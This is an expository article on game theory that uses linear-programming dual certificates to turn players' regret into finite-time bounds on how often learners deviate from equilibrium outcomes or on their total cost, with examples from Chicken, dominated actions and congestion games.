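# Finite-time bounds on average play in repeated games, proved with dual solutions

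## What does it mean to ask how fast average play converges?

When the same players repeat a game, each can learn from past payoffs which actions do well. Hartline (2026) notes in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* that software now does much of this learning, and that sellers on Airbnb, eBay, Amazon and Google Ads all use algorithms. A player's regret is the payoff the player gave up by not sticking to the best single action. By a classical theorem, if every player's regret per round becomes negligible, the record of play, averaged over time, approaches a set of probability distributions called coarse correlated equilibria.

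The theorem concerns a limit, while a finite-time bound applies to a definite number of rounds T. For example, the bound might be that two competing firms charged a high price in at most 4 per cent of the first 100,000 rounds. One way to prove such bounds is linear programming, the theory of maximising a linear quantity under linear constraints. These bounds measure how close average play is to a target, and there is more than one possible target.

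### Games and time-averaged play

In a finite game with n players, player i chooses from a finite set of actions $A_i$ and receives a payoff $u_i(a)$ that depends on the action profile $a=(a_1,\dots,a_n)$. We write $a_{-i}$ for the actions of everyone except player i. Players may also randomise by using mixed strategies. A mixed strategy $x_i$ is a probability distribution over $A_i$, and $u_i(x)$ is the expected payoff when the players draw their actions independently from their mixed strategies.

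Chicken is a convenient example. Two drivers head towards each other, and each either yields or dares. The payoffs below (Row's first, Column's second) come from Aumann (1987), *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*.

| | Column yields | Column dares |
|---|---|---|
| **Row yields** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **Row dares** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

A Nash equilibrium is a profile of mixed strategies from which no player gains by changing strategy alone. Chicken has three. In two, one driver dares and the other yields. In the third, each driver independently yields with probability 2/3.

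Now let the players repeat the game for T rounds, with player i using the mixed strategy $x_i^t$ in round t. Time-averaged play is the distribution

$$\sigma_T(a)=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T x_1^t(a_1)\,x_2^t(a_2)\cdots x_n^t(a_n).$$

Sampling from $\sigma_T$ means picking one of the T rounds at random, then drawing the actions from the strategies used in that round. If the players never randomise, $\sigma_T(a)$ is the share of rounds in which they played $a$.

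The joint distribution $\sigma_T$ contains information that the drivers' separate frequencies do not. If the drivers alternate between (yield, dare) and (dare, yield), each yields half the time and they never crash. If they alternate between both yielding and both daring, each still yields half the time, but they crash in every second round. So $\sigma_T$ can be correlated even when the players choose independently within every round. A Nash equilibrium requires independence, so there is no general reason to expect $\sigma_T$ to be one.

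### Regret, and two rules that keep it low

The external regret of player i after T rounds is

$$R_i=\max_{a_i'\in A_i}\ \sum_{t=1}^T\Big(u_i(a_i',x_{-i}^t)-u_i(x^t)\Big).$$

The comparison holds the other players' past choices fixed, ignoring how they might have reacted. In the history with a crash every second round, Row averages 3 per round and would have averaged 4 by always yielding, so $R_i=T$. In the history without crashes, Row averages 4.5, more than it would have by always yielding (4) or always daring (3.5), so its regret is negative.

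Swap regret sets a harder test. It lets the player go back and replace each action, wherever it occurred, with another one:

$$\max_{\phi:A_i\to A_i}\ \sum_{t=1}^T\sum_{a_i\in A_i}x_i^t(a_i)\Big(u_i(\phi(a_i),x_{-i}^t)-u_i(a_i,x_{-i}^t)\Big).$$

External regret is the case where φ must send every action to the same target, so swap regret is never smaller than external regret, and it can be much larger. Hartline gives a version of rock-paper-scissors in which each player's payoff is 1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and −6 for a tie. Suppose the players alternate between (scissors, paper) and (paper, scissors). Row's average payoff is 0, and no fixed action would have done better, so Row's external regret is zero. But the opponent played scissors every time Row played paper, so replacing paper with rock would have turned each of Row's losses into a win. This gives Row an average swap regret of 1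 per round.

In 1957 the statistician James Hannan proved that a player can bring $R_i/T$ down to zero or below in the limit, whatever the other players do. Many algorithms now achieve this. One is Hedge, also known as multiplicative weights, which favours actions in proportion to the exponential of their past payoffs:

$$x_i^{t+1}(a)=\frac{\exp\big(\eta\,U_i^t(a)\big)}{\sum_{b\in A_i}\exp\big(\eta\,U_i^t(b)\big)},\qquad U_i^t(a)=\sum_{s=1}^t u_i(a,x_{-i}^s).$$

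Another is online gradient ascent. Each player steps along the gradient of their own payoff and then projects back, that is, moves to the nearest point that is still a probability distribution:

$$x_i^{t+1}=\Pi_{\Delta(A_i)}\Big(x_i^t+\eta_t\,\nabla_i u_i(x^t)\Big).$$

Here $\Delta(A_i)$ is the set of mixed strategies, Π is the projection, and η or $\eta_t$ is the step size. The gradient is the list of expected payoffs $u_i(a,x_{-i}^t)$, one for each action, so both rules use the same information, but they update the probabilities differently. Suppose both drivers in Chicken start by yielding with probability 1/2. Yielding then has an expected payoff of 4 and daring 3.5. With a step size of 0.1, Hedge moves the probability of yielding to about 0.512 and gradient ascent moves it to 0.525. Gradient ascent can also reduce an action's probability to zero, which Hedge never does.

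With suitable step sizes, both rules have vanishing external regret. Neither guarantees vanishing swap regret, as Ahunbay and Bichler (2025) point out in *Semicoarse Correlated Equilibria and LP-Based Guarantees for Gradient Dynamics in Normal-Form Games*, so only the weaker of the two equilibrium notions below applies directly to these rules.

### The equilibria that match each kind of regret

Imagine a mediator who draws an action profile from a distribution σ and privately tells each player their own part. The distribution is a coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE) if, for every player i and every action $a_i'$,

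$$\mathbb E_{a\sim\sigma}\Big(u_i(a_i',a_{-i})-u_i(a)\Big)\le 0,$$

and a correlated equilibrium (CE) if, for every player i and every function $\phi:A_i\to A_i$,

$$\mathbb E_{a\sim\sigma}\Big(u_i(\phi(a_i),a_{-i})-u_i(a)\Big)\le 0.$$

In a CCE, a player must decide whether to obey the recommendation before hearing it, while in a CE the player may hear it first and then disobey (Farina, 2024, *Setting and equilibria*). Restricting φ to constant functions gives the CCE condition, so every CE is a CCE. A Nash equilibrium is a CE in which the players act independently.

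The alternating history in the altered rock-paper-scissors is a CCE but not a CE, because a player told to play paper knows that the opponent has scissors and gains by switching. When every player has only two actions, a and b, as in Chicken, the sets of CCEs and CEs are the same, because a player who deviates to always playing b changes their play only when told to play a.

Robert Aumann introduced correlated equilibrium in 1974, and his 1987 paper illustrates its advantage with the game of Chicken. Suppose one of the three profiles without a crash is drawn, each with probability 1/3, and each driver is told only their own action. A driver told to dare knows that the other will yield, so daring is best. A driver told to yield thinks the other equally likely to yield or dare, and expects 4 from yielding and 3.5 from daring, so yielding is best. The drivers together earn 10 on average, whereas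 no mixture of the three Nash equilibria gives them more than 28/3. Moulin and Vial (1978), in *Strategically zero-sum games*, were the first to study the coarse version as an equilibrium notion, while asking in which games correlation cannot improve on a Nash equilibrium that uses every action. The inequality that defines the coarse version was already in Hannan's work.

Real learners never have exactly zero regret, so approximate versions are the ones that matter. Put ε in place of 0 on the right-hand side and the conditions define an ε-CCE and an ε-CE. (For the latter, this is the convention in *Fast swap regret minimization and applications to approximate correlated equilibria* (2023). Hart and Mas-Colell, in *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium*, allow ε for each pair of actions separately, a looser condition by a factor of up to the number of actions.)

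The classical theorem now takes one line. Averaging over $\sigma_T$ means averaging over rounds, so for every player i and every fixed action $a_i'$,

$$\mathbb E_{a\sim\sigma_T}\Big(u_i(a_i',a_{-i})-u_i(a)\Big)=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T\Big(u_i(a_i',x_{-i}^t)-u_i(x^t)\Big)\le\frac{R_i}{T}.$$

Hence $\sigma_T$ is an ε-CCE, where ε is the largest $R_i/T$ among the players, or zero if that is negative. Replacing $a_i'$ with $\phi(a_i)$ in the same argument shows that $\sigma_T$ is an ε-CE, where ε is the largest swap regret divided by T. The argument holds whatever algorithms the players use, and they need not all use the same one. The difficult part is finding algorithms with low regret. Foster and Vohra did this for swap regret in 1997. Hart and Mas-Colell followed with a simpler procedure, in which a player switches from the last action to another with probability proportional to the regret for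 not having made that switch in the past.

### Linear programming and weak duality

For a fixed game, every equilibrium condition above is linear in the probabilities σ(a). The payoffs are constants and the probabilities are the unknowns. Chicken has four unknowns and, for a CCE, one constraint per player and action, which also makes four. Finding the CCE that is worst in some respect is therefore a linear programme. Let c(a) be any number attached to each action profile, for instance 1 if the profile is bad and 0 if not. Let $g_k(a)$ be the gain from deviation k at profile a, where k runs over all pairs of a player and a fixed action. The programme is

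$$\text{maximise}\ \sum_a\sigma(a)\,c(a)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sigma\ge 0,\quad \sum_a\sigma(a)=1,\quad \sum_a\sigma(a)\,g_k(a)\le 0\ \text{ for all }k.$$

To solve it, one would have to search all distributions. To prove an upper bound, one can do something easier. Attach a number γ to the constraint that the probabilities add up to one, and a multiplier $\lambda_k\ge 0$ to each deviation. Suppose these numbers satisfy

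$$c(a)\le\gamma+\sum_k\lambda_k\,g_k(a)\quad\text{for every profile }a.$$

Then every CCE σ obeys

$$\sum_a\sigma(a)\,c(a)\ \le\ \gamma\sum_a\sigma(a)+\sum_k\lambda_k\sum_a\sigma(a)\,g_k(a)\ \le\ \gamma.$$

The first step averages the assumption over σ. The second holds because the probabilities add up to one and no player gains on average by deviating. This argument is weak duality, and finding the smallest γ that works is the dual programme.

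In the game of Chicken, let c be 1 when both drivers dare and 0 otherwise, let γ = 1/5, and let each driver's deviation "always yield" have a multiplier of 1/5. If both dare, each driver would gain 2 by yielding, and the condition is 1 ≤ 1/5 + 2/5 + 2/5. If only one dares, that driver would lose 1 by yielding, and the condition is 0 ≤ 1/5 − 1/5. If both yield, it is 0 ≤ 1/5. All three inequalities hold, so the probability of a crash is at most 1/5 in every CCE of this game. This bound is the best possible, because there is a CCE in which both drivers dare with probability 1/5 and each driver dares alone with probability 2/5.

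By strong duality, the smallest γ equals the true maximum whenever both programmes have a feasible solution. *Zero-Sum Games and Linear Programming Duality* (von Stengel, 2022) derives strong duality in several ways.

The linear-programming view of correlated equilibrium (CE) owes much to Hart and Schmeidler's *Existence of Correlated Equilibria* (1989), which uses duality to prove that every finite game has a CE without first proving that it has a Nash equilibrium. In the proof's auxiliary two-player game, one side picks an action profile. The other, the deviating side, picks one of the original players, an action and a replacement for it, and receives whatever that player would gain from the replacement. A CE exists exactly when the deviating side cannot guarantee itself a positive payoff. In the key step, as von Stengel's *Correlated Equilibria* describes it, the deviating side's weights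 on replacements define a Markov chain on each original player's actions. If each player randomises according to a stationary distribution of their chain, the replacements change nothing on average and the deviating side earns zero.

### What "how fast" can refer to

Asking how fast average play converges can mean asking how fast regret falls. That depends on the algorithms, the number of actions and the range of the payoffs, and the classical theorem converts any bound on regret directly into a value of ε.

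An ε-equilibrium can be far from every exact equilibrium, even when ε is small. Suppose a single player has two buttons, one paying 1 and the other 0.99. The only equilibrium is always to press the better one. A player who always presses the worse one has a regret of 0.01 per round, so the play is a 0.01-CCE, but it is as far from equilibrium as play in this game can get. If regret falls to 0.001 per round, the player can still press the worse button in 10 per cent of the rounds. Hart and Mas-Colell observe that, because the set of correlated equilibria is compact, average play approaches the set as regret vanishes, but compactness doesn't give a rate.

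Another measure is the distance from average play to a particular outcome, usually a Nash equilibrium. In Chicken, neither player has regret if Row dares and Column yields in every round, if they do the reverse, or if they take turns, so even zero regret from the first round would not determine which of these happens. In other games all the CCEs lie near one point, and low regret is enough to bring average play close to it. To find out which case holds for an auction, Ahunbay and Bichler (2024), in *On the Uniqueness of Bayesian Coarse Correlated Equilibria*, take the distance to the Nash equilibrium as the objective c and maximise it over all the auction's CCEs.

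The classical theorem gives neither of these distances, only ε. The dual method gives them for any quantity c that is an average over action profiles. Its γ is the largest value c can take in an exact equilibrium, and in an ε-equilibrium c can exceed γ by at most ε times the sum of the multipliers. For the two buttons, with c equal to 1 on the worse one, γ is 0 and the single multiplier is 100, because each press of the worse button loses 0.01. At a regret of 0.001 per round, the worse button is therefore pressed in at most 10 per cent of rounds.

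## How does a dual solution turn regret into a finite-time bound?

The proof that drivers in Chicken crash with probability at most 1/5 in every CCE uses the equilibrium conditions in only one step, to bound each player's average gain from deviating above by zero. For learners, this gain is at most their regret per round. Replacing zero with regret per round bounds how often they crash over any number of rounds, with the same multipliers.

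### The certificate inequality

Let $\lambda_i(b)\ge 0$ be the multiplier on player i's deviation "always play b". The condition on γ and the multipliers from the previous section then reads

$$c(a)\ \le\ \gamma+\sum_i\sum_{b\in A_i}\lambda_i(b)\Big(u_i(b,a_{-i})-u_i(a)\Big)\quad\text{for every profile }a.$$

Nadav and Roughgarden, in *The Limits of Smoothness*, call multipliers of this kind a dual certificate. Now average both sides over $\sigma_T$. The left side becomes the average of c over the first T rounds. On the right, as in the classical theorem, the average gain from always playing b is at most $R_i/T$. The multipliers are non-negative, so the inequality keeps its direction:

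$$\mathbb E_{a\sim\sigma_T}\big[c(a)\big]\ \le\ \gamma+\sum_i\Big(\sum_{b\in A_i}\lambda_i(b)\Big)\frac{R_i}{T}.$$

The sum of all the multipliers is the certificate constant.

The multipliers depend only on the payoffs and on c, so we can compute them before anyone plays. The same γ and λ give a valid bound after any number of rounds because no step of the argument takes a limit. The bound depends on the players' algorithms only through their regret, so with a record of past play we could compute each $R_i$ directly and insert it into the bound, without using any theory of learning.

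In Chicken, the certificate from the previous section now gives a crash probability of at most

$$\frac15+\frac{R_1+R_2}{5T}.$$

If the drivers crash every second round, each driver's regret is T, and the bound on the share of crashes is 3/5. The true share is 1/2.

A certificate always exists, because we can set γ to the largest value of c and every multiplier to zero, but that bound is trivial. We want the smallest possible γ, which by strong duality equals the largest average of c in any CCE. No method that relies on regret alone can prove a smaller bound. If some CCE gives c an average of v, players can cycle through its action profiles in the proportions the CCE gives them, and they will have no regret while c averages v for as long as they continue. Nadav and Roughgarden apply this duality argument to the players' total cost, which is of particular interest to economists. In Chicken,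 a bound on crashes that relies on regret alone cannot go below 1/5, however long the drivers play.

### A two-by-two game

When γ = 0, the bound shrinks to zero along with regret. This happens in the small game below, where player 1 chooses the row and receives the first payoff.

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **U** | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| **D** | 0, 0 | 0, 2 |

Player 1 always earns 1 from U and 0 from D, so player 1 chooses U in any equilibrium. Player 2 prefers L against U and R against D, so (U, L) is the only equilibrium. The aim is to bound how often learners play any other pair of actions.

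Let c be 0 at (U, L) and 1 at the other three profiles. Only two deviations matter, "always U" for player 1 and "always L" for player 2. At (U, R), player 1 has nothing to gain and player 2 would gain 1 from L, so player 2's multiplier must be at least 1. At (D, R), player 2 would lose 2 by switching to L, and player 1 would gain 1 from U. Player 1's multiplier must therefore make up for the loss of 2 and still leave 1, so it must be at least 3. The multipliers 3 and 1 satisfy all four conditions with γ = 0:

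| Profile | c | Player 1's gain from U | Player 2's gain from L | 3 × first gain + 1 × second gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (U, L) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (U, R) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (D, L) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| (D, R) | 1 | 1 | −2 | 1 |

Writing $\varepsilon_i$ for $R_i/T$, we get

$$\Pr_{\sigma_T}\big[a\neq(U,L)\big]\ \le\ 3\varepsilon_1+\varepsilon_2.$$

Multiplying by T gives a form that is easier to picture: the expected number of rounds away from (U, L) is at most $3R_1+R_2$.

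No smaller bound holds in general. Suppose that in 1,000 rounds the players choose (U, L) 996 times, (U, R) three times and (D, R) once. Player 1 earns 999 and would have earned 1,000 from always playing U. Player 2 earns 996 + 2 = 998 and would have earned 999 from always playing L. Each has a regret of 1, so the bound is four rounds away from (U, L), which is exactly how many they played. The round at (D, R) earned player 2 two more than L would have, which offsets the loss from two of the three rounds at (U, R). This is why player 1's regret has a multiplier of 3. The same construction works for other average regrets $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$, with (D, R) played in a share $\varepsilon_1$ of the rounds, (U, R) in a share $2\varepsilon_1+\varepsilon_2$ and (U, L) in the rest. The bound holds with equality as long as the first two shares sum to at most 1.

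To get a number out of this we need a bound on regret. If both players use Hedge with a step size suited to T, then $\varepsilon_i$ is at most $2M_i\sqrt{\ln 2/T}$, where $M_i$ is the largest absolute payoff of player i. Here $M_1=1$ and $M_2=2$. With T = 1,000,000, the regrets per round are at most 0.00167 and 0.00333, and

$$3(0.00167)+0.00333\approx 0.0083.$$

After a million rounds, average play puts a probability of at most 0.83 per cent on everything except (U, L), which is about 8,300 rounds. For general T the bound is $10\sqrt{\ln 2/T}$. It is below 1, and therefore informative, only from the 70th round on, and it falls to 1 per cent after about 693,000 rounds.

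These are probabilities under $\sigma_T$. When players randomise, the share of rounds they actually spend away from (U, L) can be somewhat higher by chance. Standard concentration inequalities bound this excess. Over a million rounds, the chance that it is more than 0.0016 is below 1 per cent.

The multipliers stay the same if the learning rule improves. *Multiplicative Optimism for Constant Regret in Games* (2026) presents a rule that keeps each player's total regret below a constant when everyone uses it. With that rule, the expected number of rounds away from (U, L) would stay below a fixed number however long the game lasted.

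### The best certificate can depend on how much regret remains

The smallest γ gives the best bound once regret is small enough. Before then, a certificate with a larger γ and smaller multipliers can give a better one.

Suppose one player has three buttons, which pay 1, 0.99 and 0. The target c is the harm that each button does to someone else: 0 for the first, 0.1 for the second and 1 for the third. Put a multiplier λ on "always press the first button". The certificate conditions are

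$$0\le\gamma,\qquad 0.1\le\gamma+0.01\lambda,\qquad 1\le\gamma+\lambda.$$

With γ = 0, the second condition requires λ = 10, because the player loses so little by pressing the second button. The bound on average harm is then 10ε. If we instead set γ = 1/11 and λ = 10/11, the last two conditions hold with equality and the bound is (1 + 10ε)/11. The two bounds cross at ε = 0.01. At ε = 0.1, the first bound is 1, which is uninformative, and the second is 2/11, or about 0.18.

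To choose a certificate for a given ε, one can relax the original programme to allow every deviation an average gain of up to ε. The dual of this relaxed programme minimises γ plus ε times the certificate constant, instead of γ alone. Any certificate is valid at every T, so one can compute several and use whichever gives the smallest bound at the current T.

### Multipliers on replacements

If the players have low swap regret, the certificate can also use the deviations that define a correlated equilibrium. Let $\lambda_i(b,b')\ge0$ be the multiplier on "whenever you would play b, play b′ instead". At a profile a, only the replacements of the action that player i is actually playing have any effect, so the condition becomes

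$$c(a)\ \le\ \gamma+\sum_i\sum_{b'\in A_i}\lambda_i(a_i,b')\Big(u_i(b',a_{-i})-u_i(a)\Big)\quad\text{for every profile }a.$$

Let $S_i$ be player i's swap regret. To compute it, we pick the best replacement for each action b separately and add up the gains. None of these gains is negative, since replacing b with itself gains zero. If we average the condition over $\sigma_T$, the multipliers on replacements of b therefore contribute at most their sum times the best gain for b. Adding over b gives

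$$\mathbb E_{a\sim\sigma_T}\big[c(a)\big]\ \le\ \gamma+\sum_i\Big(\max_{b\in A_i}\sum_{b'\in A_i}\lambda_i(b,b')\Big)\frac{S_i}{T}.$$

The certificate constant, the sum of all the multipliers, also gives a valid bound here, but this version is sharper when the multipliers are spread over several actions, because each unit of swap regret comes from replacing one particular action.

The simplest use is to rule out bad actions. An action b is strictly dominated with gap δ if another action b′ earns the player at least δ more whatever the others do. Let c be 1 when player i plays b and 0 otherwise, with γ = 0 and a single multiplier $\lambda_i(b,b')=1/\delta$. When the player plays b, the condition holds because the gain from the replacement is at least δ. When the player plays anything else, both sides are zero. Hence

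$$\Pr_{\sigma_T}\big[a_i=b\big]\ \le\ \frac{S_i}{\delta T}.$$

A player with a swap regret of 0.001 per round can play an action with a gap of 0.1 in at most 1 per cent of rounds. If only a mixture of actions dominates b, dividing the multiplier 1/δ among them in the proportions of the mixture gives the same bound. The bound also covers all of the player's strictly dominated actions together, with δ as the smallest gap, because the constant depends only on the largest sum of multipliers for any one action.

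### Why external regret does not rule out dominated actions

When a player has only two actions, the same argument works with external regret. Always playing b′ gains at least δ in rounds where the player chose b and nothing in rounds where the player chose b′. So the probability of b is at most $R_i/(\delta T)$. The bound of $\varepsilon_1$ on the probability of D in the two-by-two game is an example.

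A third action breaks this. In some rounds the player may choose an action that does better than b′, and always playing b′ would then lose money. The losses can cancel what the player would gain by avoiding b. Viossat and Zapechelnyuk (2012), in *No-regret Dynamics and Fictitious Play*, give a game in which this happens. Both players receive the same payoff, and it does not matter which of them plays which action:

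| Actions the two players choose | Payoff to each |
|---|---|
| both A | 2 |
| one A, one B | 1 |
| one A, one C | −4 |
| both B | 0 |
| one B, one C | −1 |
| both C | −2 |

B beats C by at least 1 against every action, so C is strictly dominated. Once we remove C, A beats B, so (A, A) is the only Nash equilibrium. If the players instead rotate through (A, A), (B, B) and (C, C), each averages 0. Against the same opponent, always playing A would average −1/3, always playing B would average 0, and always playing C would do far worse. Neither player has any external regret, although both play a dominated action in a third of the rounds.

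The share of C can exceed a third. If the players alternate between (A, A) and (C, C), they again average 0, and a player who always played B instead would also average 0, so this is a CCE in which each player chooses C half the time. The certificate with γ = 1/2 and a multiplier of 1/2 on player 1's deviation "always B" shows that no CCE has a larger share. Its right side is 1/2 plus half of player 1's gain from switching to B. That gain is at least 1 when player 1 plays C, at least −1 when player 1 plays A, and 0 when player 1 plays B, so the right side is at least 1, at least 0, and exactly 1/2, respectively. Player 1 therefore chooses C with probability at most $1/2+R_1/(2T)$, and no stronger bound follows from low external regret in this game.

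Low swap regret proves much more. Give each player a multiplier of 4 on replacing C with B and 1 on replacing B with A, and let c be 1 everywhere except at (A, A). The tightest case is the profile (C, B). Player 1 would gain 1 from replacing C, which contributes 4. Player 2 would lose 3 by replacing B with A while player 1 plays C, which contributes −3. The sum is exactly the 1 that we need. The other profiles also satisfy the condition with γ = 0, so

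$$\Pr_{\sigma_T}\big[a\neq(A,A)\big]\ \le\ \frac{4(S_1+S_2)}{T}.$$

The multiplier on C must exceed three times the multiplier on B. In games that require eliminating more actions in sequence, the multipliers can grow with each step.

In another of Viossat and Zapechelnyuk's games, the players can play dominated actions in every round and still have no external regret. It starts from a coordination game in which both players earn 1 if they both choose A or both choose B, and 0 otherwise. Each action also has an inferior copy, A⁻ or B⁻, which works the same way but earns its user δ less. If the players alternate between (A⁻, A⁻) and (B⁻, B⁻), each earns 1 − δ per round. Always playing A would match the opponent only half the time and earn 1/2 per round, so neither player has positive external regret if δ is at most 1/2. Their swap regret is δ per round, because they could have used the originals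 throughout. The swap-regret bound on the fraction of dominated play is therefore δ/δ = 1, which they reach.

The opponent's behaviour can also be simple. In an example from *Regret Minimization in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (2013), the column player uses only two actions, and the row player still chooses a dominated action 25 per cent of the time in a CCE.

Some learning rules may avoid all this. Under Hedge, the accumulated payoff of a dominated action b falls at least δ further behind that of b′ in every round, so the probability of playing b after t rounds is at most $e^{-\eta\delta t}$, and the expected number of rounds with b over the whole game is at most $1+1/(\eta\delta)$. More generally, *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (2023) shows that "mean-based" algorithms, which include Hedge, play dominated actions in a vanishing share of rounds. Viossat and Zapechelnyuk prove that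 in two-player games dominated actions also disappear under a family of rules that includes regret matching, in which a player chooses actions in proportion to the regret for not having played them more. These proofs use how the algorithm picks its actions, whereas a CCE certificate uses only the size of the regret, which can also be small for algorithms that pick actions differently.

### Welfare bounds are dual solutions too

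So far c has been a probability or a harm. When c is the players' total cost, the certificate bounds how inefficient learners can be. Economists and computer scientists had worked with such bounds for years before Nadav and Roughgarden identified them as dual solutions.

Suppose each player i pays a cost $C_i(a)$ and wants to keep it low, and let $C(a)=\sum_iC_i(a)$. Let $a^*$ be the profile with the lowest total cost. The price of anarchy is the total cost in the worst equilibrium divided by $C(a^*)$. Roughgarden (2015), in *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy*, calls a game smooth if there are numbers α and μ < 1 such that

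$$\sum_iC_i(a_i^*,a_{-i})\ \le\ \alpha\,C(a^*)+\mu\,C(a)\quad\text{for every profile }a.$$

(Roughgarden writes λ for α and requires the inequality for every profile in place of $a^*$, but the bound below needs it only for the optimal profile.) The left side is the sum of the costs each player would have after switching alone to their part of the optimal profile. Smoothness means that this sum stays moderate even if the others are not playing their parts.

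To see the dual solution, subtract both sides from C(a) and divide by 1 − μ:

$$C(a)\ \le\ \frac{\alpha}{1-\mu}\,C(a^*)+\frac1{1-\mu}\sum_i\Big(C_i(a)-C_i(a_i^*,a_{-i})\Big).$$

This is the certificate condition with c = C. The term in large brackets is player i's gain from always playing $a_i^*$, its multiplier is 1/(1 − μ), and γ is α/(1 − μ) times the optimal cost. Averaging over $\sigma_T$ gives

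$$\mathbb E_{a\sim\sigma_T}\big[C(a)\big]\ \le\ \frac{\alpha}{1-\mu}\,C(a^*)+\frac1{1-\mu}\sum_i\frac{R_i}{T}.$$

Roughgarden derives the same inequality round by round and then lets the last term vanish. The players need not know the optimal profile, because regret is measured against the best fixed action. Low regret therefore also limits how much player $i$ could have gained by always playing $a_i^*$.

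Congestion games are the standard example. Each player picks a set of resources, such as the roads on a route, and the cost of using a resource depends on how many players use it. Suppose a resource costs px + q per user when x players use it, with p and q non-negative. Let z be the number of its users at a and y the number at $a^*$. A player who switches alone to the optimal route finds at most z + 1 users there, so the resource contributes at most y(p(z + 1) + q) to the left side of the smoothness inequality. For whole numbers y and z,

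$$y(z+1)\le\tfrac53y^2+\tfrac13z^2.$$

Adding up over the resources gives α = 5/3 and μ = 1/3, so γ is 5/2 times the optimal cost and every player's multiplier is 3/2. Suppose 20 drivers have an optimal total driving time of 400 minutes a day, and each has a regret of one minute per day. Their average daily total is then at most 1,000 + 30 minutes. Regret accounts for only 30 of those minutes. The rest is 5/2 times the optimum, and further learning does not reduce that factor.

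When players maximise payoffs, the signs change. If $\sum_iu_i(a_i^*,a_{-i})\ge\alpha W(a^*)-\mu W(a)$ for a welfare function W that is at least the sum of the payoffs, average welfare is at least

$$\frac{\alpha}{1+\mu}W(a^*)-\frac1{1+\mu}\sum_i\frac{R_i}{T}.$$

One of Roughgarden's examples is a set of simultaneous second-price auctions, where each item goes to its highest bidder at the second-highest bid. If extra items are worth less to bidders who already have others, and nobody bids more for a set of items than it is worth to them, then α = μ = 1. Learners therefore achieve at least half of the best possible welfare, minus half of their total regret per round.

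The best choice of α and μ can depend on how much regret remains, as with the three buttons. Roughgarden also considers relative regret, where each player's cost is at most 1 + ε times that of the best fixed action. For the congestion games above, α = 5/3 and μ = 1/3 give a ratio of (5 + 5ε)/(2 − ε), which rises with ε and gives no bound once ε reaches 2. Christodoulou and colleagues obtained a bound for every ε by adjusting α and μ to ε.

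### A separate multiplier for each player

Smoothness gives all players the same multiplier, 1/(1 − μ), so its certificate can use only their total regret. The resulting bound covers any distribution in which the players' gains from switching to $a_i^*$ add up to at most zero, even if one player gains a lot and another loses a lot. Nadav and Roughgarden call these distributions average coarse correlated equilibria (average CCEs). They prove that the best smoothness bound equals the worst ratio over this set, which includes every CCE. If some average CCE is worse than every CCE, smoothness overstates how badly learners can do.

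The example has two jobs, of weights 2 and 1, that each choose one of two machines. When the total weight on a machine is 1, 2 or 3, the delay is 1, 2 or 3 on machine 1 and 1, 2 or 4 on machine 2 (apart from a tiny term that breaks a tie). A job's weighted delay is its weight times the delay of its machine. The optimal profile puts the heavy job on machine 1 and the light job on machine 2, for a total weighted delay of 5.

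| Heavy job, light job | Total cost | Heavy job's gain from machine 1 | Light job's gain from machine 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 9 | 0 | 2 |
| 2, 2 | 12 | 4 | 0 |
| 2, 1 | 5 | −2 | −3 |

With a common multiplier, the best choice is 7/9 and γ is 80/9, or about 8.89. The last row prevents anything better, because there both jobs would lose by switching, and a larger multiplier makes those losses count for more. If the multipliers can differ, the heavy job gets 23/24 and the light job 5/12. The light job's deviation is the costlier one in the last row, so lowering its multiplier relaxes that constraint. Now γ is 49/6, or about 8.17, and the finite-time bound is

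$$\mathbb E_{a\sim\sigma_T}\big[C(a)\big]\ \le\ 8.17+0.96\,\frac{R_1}{T}+0.42\,\frac{R_2}{T}.$$

The ratio of the bound to the optimal cost falls from 16/9 to 49/30. The difference grows without limit as the second machine is made slower under full load. In symmetric games, where all players have the same actions and each player's cost depends only on their own action and how many others choose each action, a common multiplier is just as good.

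*When Smoothness is Not Enough* (2019) uses a linear programme to compute the exact price of anarchy for a whole class of games at once, including congestion games. The programme produces both a worst-case game and a matching proof by a generalised smoothness argument. *Game Efficiency through Linear Programming Duality* (2017) starts instead from the programme that minimises total cost with no reference to equilibrium. It then uses the equilibrium to build a dual solution, and the dual constraint is the smoothness inequality. Ahunbay's *First-order (coarse) correlated equilibria in non-concave games* (2025) separates the two approaches and extends the one that optimises over equilibria to gradient ascent, where the dual solution becomes a Lyapunov function.

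### The choice of target

A certificate for total cost bounds only total cost. Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues (2026), in *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy*, prove that in some congestion games with linear costs, every player can choose a strictly dominated action in every round while regret per round falls as fast as 1/T. The factor of 5/2 guaranteed by smoothness still holds in these games. The proof uses algorithms chosen adversarially to follow a cycle of such actions, so the result is not evidence that Hedge would behave this way. But it does show that a welfare bound and low regret together don't rule out obvious mistakes by the players.

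Another weakness of total cost as a target is that it can change when the players' incentives don't. If we add to one player's cost an amount that depends only on what the others do, the player's gain from every deviation stays the same, and so do regret, the equilibria and the behaviour of Hedge or gradient ascent. But total cost changes, and so does its ratio to the optimum. Piliouras and colleagues use this to construct two-player congestion games with positive, increasing costs of the form px + q in which the price of anarchy is arbitrarily large. The bound of 5/2 doesn't cover these games because q is negative. If c is instead the probability of leaving (U, L), or the probability of a dominated action, the added amount changes neither side of the certificate condition, so the old multipliers still work.

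## How fast does regret fall?

In a certificate's bound on the average of c, only the regret term depends on T. If regret grows like √T, the bound's excess over γ shrinks like 1/√T, so a certificate constant ten times as large requires a hundred times as many rounds to reach the same excess. If regret stays below a fixed number for all T, the excess shrinks like 1/T, and ten times as many rounds are enough.

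Let d be the largest number of actions that any of the n players has. Payoffs lie between 0 and 1 unless stated otherwise. For payoffs in an interval of length B, all the regret bounds are multiplied by B.

### Hedge

Write $u^t(a)$ for what action a would have earned a player in round t, and $U^t(a)$ for the sum of these payoffs up to round t. The standard proof for Hedge follows the logarithm of the average weight:

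$$\Phi_t=\ln\Big(\frac1d\sum_a e^{\eta U^t(a)}\Big),\qquad \Phi_0=0.$$

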